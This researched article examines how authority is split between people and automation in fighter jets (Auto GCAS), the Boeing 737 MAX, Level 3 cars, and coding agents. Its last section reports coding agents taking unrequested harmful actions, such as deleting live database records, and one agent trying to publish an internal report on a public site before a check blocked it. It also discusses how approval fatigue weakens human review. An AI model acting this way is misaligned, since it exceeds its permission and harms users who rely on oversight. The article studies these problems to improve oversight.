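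In one condition, the computer only gave warnings and advice. In the other, it could also send the crew or shut down the plant on its own. Accidents, such as flooding or a pump running dry, were far more common when only the person could act. For severe faults, the computer's intervention also limited the loss of water, whether or not its warnings were reliable.

People did better with small leaks, especially when the warnings were reliable. Inagaki also concluded that people should stay involved to prevent unnecessary shut-downs. The chapter gives statistical tests but not the average number of accidents, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

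The experiment led the researchers to add level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At this level, the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, and the person cannot veto the action. The announcement is meant to reduce surprise when there is no time to wait for a response.

Removing the veto may also reduce the operator's mental workload. Inagaki describes a 2001 computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. Level 6, which allows a veto, gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7, which doesn't, placed the least mental demand on the operator. So the best level depends partly on whether the designer is more worried about delay or overload.

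### Warnings that leave the action to the pilot

Many cockpit systems leave the pilot to act because they can warn the pilot early enough. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives typical times. An airliner's terrain-warning system sounds a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground and a more urgent warning at 20 to 30 seconds. The system that warns of other aircraft tells the pilot to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot should respond within five seconds.

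Even with enough time, people may respond wrongly. In July 2002, two airliners were on course to collide over southern Germany. Their warning systems gave coordinated advice, for one crew to descend and the other to climb. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided. Pilots who are free to reject bad advice can also reject good advice, and here each crew's safety depended on the other crew following the advice it was given.

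A pilot can also make the right decision but carry it out incompletely. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard a "Pull Up" warning. The pilot immediately raised the nose and applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that the crew had extended to descend faster. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the speed brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want them extended at full thrust.

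This kind of help would have completed an action the pilot had already begun. A machine that starts an action by itself is harder to justify. Inagaki argues that a machine may take life-saving action without a direct command if the operator has approved such action in advance.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes such action. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it saved a student pilot in an F-16 fighter. The student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G, which made him feel over eight times his normal weight. The jet fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio to recover, but the student couldn't respond. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb when he was less than four seconds from death.

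The system works in five steps:

1. It uses the aircraft's position, altitude and movement to predict its path.
2. It compares the path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot to pull up.
4. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the wings level and begins a 5-G climb at the last moment.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

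According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the calculation also accounts for what the aircraft can do. The pilot can override the system at any time. Inagaki places the system at level 4 when it gives a warning and level 6 when it takes control.

A simplified calculation shows how late "the last moment" can be. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. It needs one second to roll upright. A 5-G pull then leaves about 4 G to bend its path upwards, since 1 G offsets its weight. The height it needs is roughly:

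height = 125 × 1 + 250² ÷ (4 × 9.81) × (1 − cos 30°) = about 340 metres

From 1,000 metres above flat ground, the machine could wait about five seconds before acting. A real system also needs a safety margin and has to allow for hills.

The researchers chose the agent's delay in Space Navigator, but in an automatic pull-up the delay depends on the aircraft's speed, its dive angle and the terrain. The pilot has authority for as long as they can still recover the aircraft without the machine.

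### Three rules, in order

Shapiro lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or otherwise put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly close to other aircraft.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the last priority because a needless pull-up could expose a pilot to enemy fire or bring the jet dangerously close to another aircraft. If needless pull-ups happened often, pilots might also switch the system off and lose its protection.

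False activations can easily outnumber real ones because crashes are rare. Suppose that without an automatic pull-up system, a pilot would hit the ground once in 100,000 flying hours. If the system pulled up needlessly once in 1,000 hours, there would be 100 needless pull-ups for every crash it prevented. Acting late reduces the number of needless pull-ups, since many pilots who seem to be heading for the ground are about to pull up anyway.

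In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied why test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it partly because its algorithm was free of nuisance activations and because training demonstrated its reliability. They also wanted it to recover the aircraft as they would have. Because this was a case study of test pilots, it doesn't show how much each factor mattered or whether ordinary squadron pilots would respond the same way.

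The preference for a familiar manoeuvre resembles a result from the muscle-stimulation experiments, in which people accepted a machine's movement more readily when it matched what they were trying to do. But an unconscious pilot isn't trying to do anything, and Lyons and colleagues studied trust rather than the feeling of control.

### How many pilots has it saved?

Auto GCAS took a long time to reach service. Shapiro reports that a version was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or couldn't react fast enough to avoid the ground, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

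In testing that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and represented real flying, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an earlier count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of the F-22 cases, from 2020, as completely confirmed.

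AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The list of saves isn't enough to confirm that figure, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out needless pull-ups. Still, the saves are strong evidence that an automatic pull-up can work when no warning would have helped. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin putting the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

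### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner also acted without a command, but with disastrous results. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

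The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

On the Lion Air flight, a sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report that the captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who couldn't keep the nose up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault. They cut power to the motor and reached their destination.

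Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognising and correcting an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached its limit of 2.5 degrees in ten.

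The US National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews faced several problems at once rather than the single one the test pilots had to diagnose.

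By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and US regulators had told airlines how to respond. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while American and French investigators thought the final report should have given more weight to how the crew had handled the aircraft.

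### Why the outcomes differed

Auto GCAS and MCAS had different purposes and flew on very different aircraft, so comparing them can't isolate one cause, but several differences are still relevant.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS at the time of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | At the last moment before a predicted crash | When one sensor showed too steep an angle |
| Effect of a false activation | An unnecessary climb | A push towards the ground |
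| How it ended | Returned control once the path was safe | Could act again after the pilot countered it |
| What pilots knew | Test pilots' training demonstrated how reliable it was | Pilots hadn't been told before the first crash |
| What it needed from the pilot | Nothing | A correct response within seconds |

The last difference is probably the most important. Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot no longer has time to act, whereas MCAS could create an emergency by itself and leave the pilot little time to correct it. In Inagaki's terms, MCAS had authority when its mistakes were very dangerous and the pilot was unlikely to catch them.

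Knowing about the software would have helped the first crew understand what was happening, and a crew can't approve automatic action in advance without knowing about it. But the Ethiopian crash suggests that knowledge wasn't enough. Nor was the ability to override MCAS, which both crews had.

The captain of the Lion Air flight could undo each automatic movement but couldn't stop the next one, which made the override much less useful. A similar conflict had occurred in 1994, when an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan. According to Inagaki, the pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot used the stabiliser to raise it, and the aircraft stalled.

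Amy Pritchett, an aerospace researcher, criticises the wider habit of expecting people to notice subtle problems and take over instantly in situations they rarely practise. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, she adds that most automated systems can't detect when they've reached their limits and signal for help. MCAS didn't compare its two sensors, so conflicting readings couldn't make it stop.

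Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, made the software's safety depend much less on how quickly pilots correct it. The new software compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots can still correct the software, and they train for the failure in a simulator.

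## Handing the wheel back: automated cars

Auto GCAS gives the aircraft back to the pilot once the danger has passed. But an automated car often returns control because roadworks, bad weather or a fault has created a situation it can't handle, and the driver may have been watching a film until then.

The driver's duties depend on the car's level of driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering body SAE International. This scale differs from Sheridan and Verplank's. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can manage the driving even if nobody responds.

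### The steps of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as a series of stages, from noticing the alert to steering or braking. The table also includes the manoeuvre that follows.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices a sound, light, vibration or hazard | Time until the eyes first move |
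| Eyes to the road | Looks up from a screen or book | Time until the eyes reach the road |
| Hands to the wheel | Puts things down and moves hands and feet into place | Time until the hands touch the wheel |
| Understanding the scene | Works out what is wrong, where other cars are and what to do | Mirror checks, which are only a clue |
| Stable manoeuvre | Brakes or steers without creating a new danger | How hard the driver brakes or steers, and how close the car comes to a collision |

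These steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the problem. Takeover time usually runs from the alert to the driver's first action. Many experimenters count a 2-degree turn of the wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as that action, so a driver who swerves the wrong way can still have a short takeover time.

Drivers can also put their hands on the wheel well before they understand the scene. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still failed to stop the car from crashing into an object. Wen and colleagues conclude that engagement is mainly mental. A driver who expects the car to brake can wait for it to do so, even while looking at an obstacle with both hands on the wheel.

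### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. In one experiment, people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they got a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Drivers with time to spare often check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before taking over.

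In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with 3 seconds available responded after 1.14 seconds on average, leaving 1.86 for the manoeuvre. With 7 seconds, they responded after 3.04, leaving 3.96. About half of the extra four seconds therefore appears to have gone into preparing to act, though this split is only approximate because the averages come from different experiments.

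Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Looking at something that leaves the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

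Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each condition multiplies the takeover time. Suppose a Level 3 car sounds an urgent alert on an empty road while the driver is looking at a fixed screen. The model predicts 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20:

takeover time = 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds

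At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 117 metres before the driver acted instead of 78.

Real takeovers could be slower than these averages. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, which gave many of them recent practice, whereas a car owner might face a first takeover after months of uneventful driving. The averages also exclude people who never responded. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because they can't get hurt.

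Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average driver. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have more variation between drivers (correlation 0.82), but they warn against using their results to decide how much time drivers need to take over safely.

### How well they then drive

In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), Gold, Happee and Bengler used 753 takeovers from simulator experiments to build formulas that predict the takeover time, how close the car comes to a collision and the chance of a crash. In each takeover, two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane. The formulas also worked well on 729 takeovers from five other experiments, though they predicted braking less accurately.

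The time available, traffic density and previous practice had the largest effects. Drivers' previous activity explained little, which seems to conflict with the large effect of holding a device. But Zhang and colleagues also found that mentally demanding tasks had no reliable effect on takeover time, so the main delay may come from having to free the hands rather than from mental demand.

A fast response can be a bad sign. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. One earlier review concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

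### Ten seconds, then a stop

Ten seconds is also the minimum in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for Level 3 cars. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

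The handover works as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a request to take over, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It keeps driving and turns off any entertainment on its own screens.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the demand stronger and adds a warning the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
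4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distance from the demand to the stop is:

distance = 36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

This assumes that the car holds its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

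These ten seconds differ from the time available in most simulator experiments, where the car reaches the obstacle when the time runs out. Under Regulation No. 157, the car must keep driving safely during the takeover demand, and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet all the requirements, so the driver has the least time to take over when help is most needed.

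The car must also check that the driver can respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a transition demand. In the worst case, someone who suddenly fell asleep could travel for 45 seconds before the demand, or about 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h.

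Under the United Nations rules, when a driver takes hold of the wheel after a demand, the car may switch off the automation only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are mainly on the road ahead. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. But a camera can't confirm that the driver has understood the scene, and the people who crashed despite holding the wheel and watching the road might have passed the attention check. Turning off the car's screen also doesn't stop the driver from using a phone.

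### Wider rules, fewer Level 3 cars

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that a system drives at least as well as a competent human. The rules aren't yet in force in countries that use the same treaty as Regulation No. 157. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object to the draft, Regulation No. 185. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object, and an official quoted by CTV News expected it to come into force in January 2027.

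China helped write the global rules for automated driving systems and is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China also plans stronger requirements for training users.

Two German manufacturers have retreated from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz left its Drive Pilot system out of the updated S-Class in 2026. In the United States, InsideEVs reports, Drive Pilot had worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 miles per hour. It cost $2,500 a year. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes blamed the difficulty of getting approval state by state and the system's limited value to customers.

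According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, too few customers wanted a system that had a top speed of 95 km/h and required them to be ready to take over within seconds. Mercedes says Level 3 will return but hasn't said when. In its press material for the new S-Class, Mercedes-Benz promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, which leaves the driver responsible at all times. S&P Global Mobility (2026) likewise refers to BMW's "former" Level 3 system and describes a much cheaper replacement that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h while the driver supervises.

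The newer systems remove the formal handover but require the driver to watch continuously, a job Bainbridge thought people did badly. The European Transport Safety Council makes the same criticism in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, arguing that drivers become less attentive as the system improves, yet remain fully responsible in law and may have only a split second to intervene.

### Feeling in control at the wheel

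Wen and colleagues think that feeling in control could help keep drivers attentive. People pay more attention to things they control, so a driver who no longer feels in control of the car may stop monitoring it and respond late. Their review supports parts of this argument, but they cite no experiment that tests all of it.

Some evidence suggests that assistance weakens the feeling of control. In one simulator experiment, the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers reported less control than when they drove unaided. Wen and colleagues suggest that the drivers noticed the corrections. In Wen's dot-steering experiment, by contrast, hidden help strengthened the feeling of control, but only when the dot responded late. A car normally responds at once, so a correction is easier to notice.

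The kind of help also affects how much control people feel. In an experiment with a remotely operated construction machine, the computer blended the operator's path with an ideal one. Performance improved, and operators felt about as much in control as they did with manual operation. When the computer instead helped the machine reach the goal without following the operator's path, their sense of control fell sharply. To feel in control, people seem to need to see the machine respond to their movements as well as reach the right place.

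The evidence that a weak feeling of control slows a takeover is weaker. Drivers using cruise control brake more slowly in an emergency than those controlling their own speed. But Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to unprepared muscles and the delay from switching tasks, either of which could also slow a driver who felt fully in control. Zhang's model predicts that a takeover takes 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and 1.62 at Level 2 under otherwise similar conditions, but Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, which could explain the difference.

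Testing the effect of felt control by itself would require changing the feeling without changing what the driver sees or does. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) describes a possible way to do this. Its 24 participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 90 of every 105 trials, the computer stopped the circle regardless of when they pressed, and they knew this would happen often. In half of those 90, the circle flashed when they pressed the key.

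Participants rated their control over stopping the circle at 6.08 out of 10 with the flash and 5.82 without it. Flashes at random times lowered the rating, and a flash from another object didn't raise it, so the flash helped only when it came from the circle in response to the keypress. This is evidence that acknowledging a command strengthens felt control, and it is more direct than the evidence from the earlier delay experiments. But the gain was small, and the command itself did nothing.

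An automated car could acknowledge a press on the pedal in a similar way, and researchers could then measure whether drivers took over sooner or better. Until someone tests this, designers have little reason to add such a signal, because it might make drivers feel involved without making them readier to drive.

### Trading control or sharing it

A Level 3 car trades control, while other designs share it continuously. In a simplified form:

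steering angle = (1 − a) × driver's angle + a × machine's angle

Here a is the machine's share of the steering, from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees, the machine steers 6 and a is 0.25, the combined steering angle is 9 degrees. Trading control switches a between 1 and 0, while sharing control keeps it in between. If the machine steers by applying force to the steering wheel, the driver can feel which way it is steering and push back.

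Sharing control avoids much of the delay in a takeover because the driver's hands are already on the wheel and the driver doesn't have to put down a phone first. The drawback is that the driver can't do anything else. Wen and colleagues favour systems that detect what the driver intends and help with it, since people feel more in control when a partner shares their goal.

But drivers can come to depend on shared steering too. In simulator research that Wen and colleagues describe, the link between where drivers looked and how they steered weakened as the machine did more. How much drivers relied on the guidance also strongly affected how well they changed lanes, especially when the guidance failed. A driver sharing the wheel may not notice that the guidance has stopped, whereas traded control at least gives a clear signal that the machine is giving up control.

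Drivers' feeling of control after a handover may also be a poor guide to how well they are driving. In an experiment with pairs of people, those who had learned a task together felt much more in control when they later did it alone, though they performed no better. If drivers react the same way, taking back the wheel could make them feel in control before they are driving well.

These experiments don't compare traded and shared steering in the same emergency, so they can't show which is safer. Sharing seems better suited to a car that needs help often or at short notice, and trading to one that can drive for long periods and give plenty of warning. A car can also combine the two. Regulation No. 157 allows it to keep correcting the steering after a handover and gradually withdraw this help, in effect lowering *a* in steps. The regulation forbids the car to switch automatically to another system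 that keeps steering or controlling the speed, a switch that could leave the driver unsure who is driving.

### Letting the car stop instead

The most reliable way to avoid a bad takeover is to build a car that doesn't need one. A car can stop when something goes wrong, while an aircraft has to keep flying as the pilot works out the problem. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, even if nobody responds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and the UN forum has amended its existing rules to cover cars without traditional driver controls.

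The main argument for this approach is that no alert works on everyone. If drivers respond in time to 999 of every 1,000 transition demands, a fleet that issues a million demands a year will still have 1,000 without a timely response. A better alert might halve that number, but the car would still need a way to handle the other 500. Once it can stop safely every time, safety no longer depends on the driver's reaction time.

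A stop isn't always safe, however. If a car can't reach the hard shoulder, Regulation No. 157 allows it to stop in its own lane, where other vehicles could hit it. Cars limited to 60 km/h don't have to be able to change lanes. A stop may also be dangerous in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. The car has to carry out the manoeuvre with whatever still works, so a failure of its brakes, power supply or sensors could prevent this manoeuvre too. Preparing for that requires backup equipment, which adds to the cost.

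Under Regulation No. 157, once the car has stopped, it can't move off again until someone operates it by hand. But a driver who takes over from a standstill in a safe place has more than ten seconds to put down the phone, look around and work out what went wrong before moving.

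## Approving and waiting: coding agents and chat assistants

A coding agent can wait at almost any point, because a half-finished program on a screen does no harm, whereas a car has to find somewhere safe to stop if the driver doesn't respond. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Most of its commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but others can delete a database or publish private code.

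Since waiting is safe, designers can make the agent ask before it acts, but a developer may then face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. The main alternatives differ in who decides and when.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a command runs | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by action | The developer, each time | Read and answer every request |
| Approval by plan | The developer, once for a group of actions | Judge the plan before work starts |
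| Interruption | The agent, unless the developer stops it | Watch the work |
| Automated check | A separate program that allows or blocks each action | Deal with what the program won't allow |

An agent that needs the developer's approval for each action is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. One that runs commands without approval and then shows what it has done is closer to level 7, although the developer can still interrupt it.

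### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops.

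These trends are consistent, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent may have given up long before 750 sessions. Because Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, users who changed the setting could only move towards more automation.

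People seem to have interrupted mostly to steer the work rather than to prevent damage. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

Interrupting an agent works as oversight only if someone notices the problem in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching applies to developers too. Interrupting an agent also can't undo what it has already done. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of about a million by agents that other companies had built on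 Anthropic's models.

The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Developers do not have to watch an agent that stops when it needs help, but Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention to the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

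Careful reviewers could also produce the 97% approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, an alert reviewer would approve those 97. A better test of carelessness is whether people refuse a command that they clearly should.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though approving it had no effect. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

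| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In practice, people might read more carefully if the check handled the routine requests and left them only a few.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They weren't working on their own code and knew they were in a study, so they may have felt nothing was at stake. Developers protecting their own projects might do better.

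Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands. Without that figure, readers can't judge how useful the check is, because a check that blocked every command would also catch every dangerous one.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. With the automated check, the figure was 2.4%. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two arrangements, and a language model graded the harm.

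By June 2026, nearly half of developers using Claude Code from the command line had already written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. For these developers, the automated check replaces little or no review. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

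### When approval goes back to the person

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a performance trigger like the one that gave the engine gauges back to the Navy's participants, but it measures the machine's performance instead of the person's.

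In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. If the agent had instead tried two more public sites and been blocked each time, the third block would have returned approval to the user. The limit of three catches an agent stuck on one step, while the limit of twenty catches one that keeps straying but does acceptable work in between.

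Unlike a driver, the developer can take as long as they like to work out what is happening. But they may have been away for an hour, and they return to the kind of request that most testers approved without noticing the danger. Knowing that the check has just blocked several actions may make them more careful, though the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment's results if such reviews are rare and deliberate, since the testers did worst when the dangerous request followed many others.

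### Does the design wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that the problem lies in how companies design agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them.
2. People fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.
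3. Because they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and knowledge they need to catch mistakes.
4. If developers train the agent on people's approvals, careless approvals reward confident, easily skimmed output, which makes careful review even less likely.

The third step is Bainbridge's argument applied to software. It may matter a great deal for heavy users, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. An automated check reduces tedious requests, but it could make the loss of skill worse because the developer sees even less of the work. The check looks for dangerous actions, so it won't detect a harmless program that does the wrong thing.

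Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that people judge a search engine's results themselves, while an agent acts. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. Mitchell and colleagues, for their part, rely on earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of AI or automation, and present the training loop in the fourth step as a possibility rather than something they have observed.

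They propose that people regularly do the work without the agent, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. A company could use the results to decide when a reviewer needs a rest.

### Fewer, larger decisions

They also propose letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before the person reviews all the changes together, in the hope that people will do better with fewer, larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this idea, but it may overstate how much more attention people pay to plans than to single commands. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so they may reject it because they prefer another approach.

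Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place checks in a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images and did other jobs. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. For example, one agent reported choosing 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

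The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time. In simplified form, for each stretch of work between checks:

expected time = time to check + sum of (probability that the first error is at a given step × time to find it, correct it and redo the work from there)

Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and redoing a step takes 30 seconds. An error spoils every later step until someone corrects it. If we ignore any new errors in the redone work, the number of checks has the following effect.

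| When the person checks | Steps the agent redoes on average |
|---|---|
| At the end | 2.4 |
| After step 5 and at the end | 1.4 |
| After every step | 0.5 |

The check after step 5 saves about 29 seconds of redoing, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. Going from two checks to ten saves another 27 seconds, only about 3 seconds per extra check.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents with planted errors. People finished 13.54% faster when they checked at the points the model chose than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The main experiment didn't include a condition with a check after every step, so the argument against checking that often is based on the model and on complaints from people in the first study, one of whom would rather have done the work themselves.

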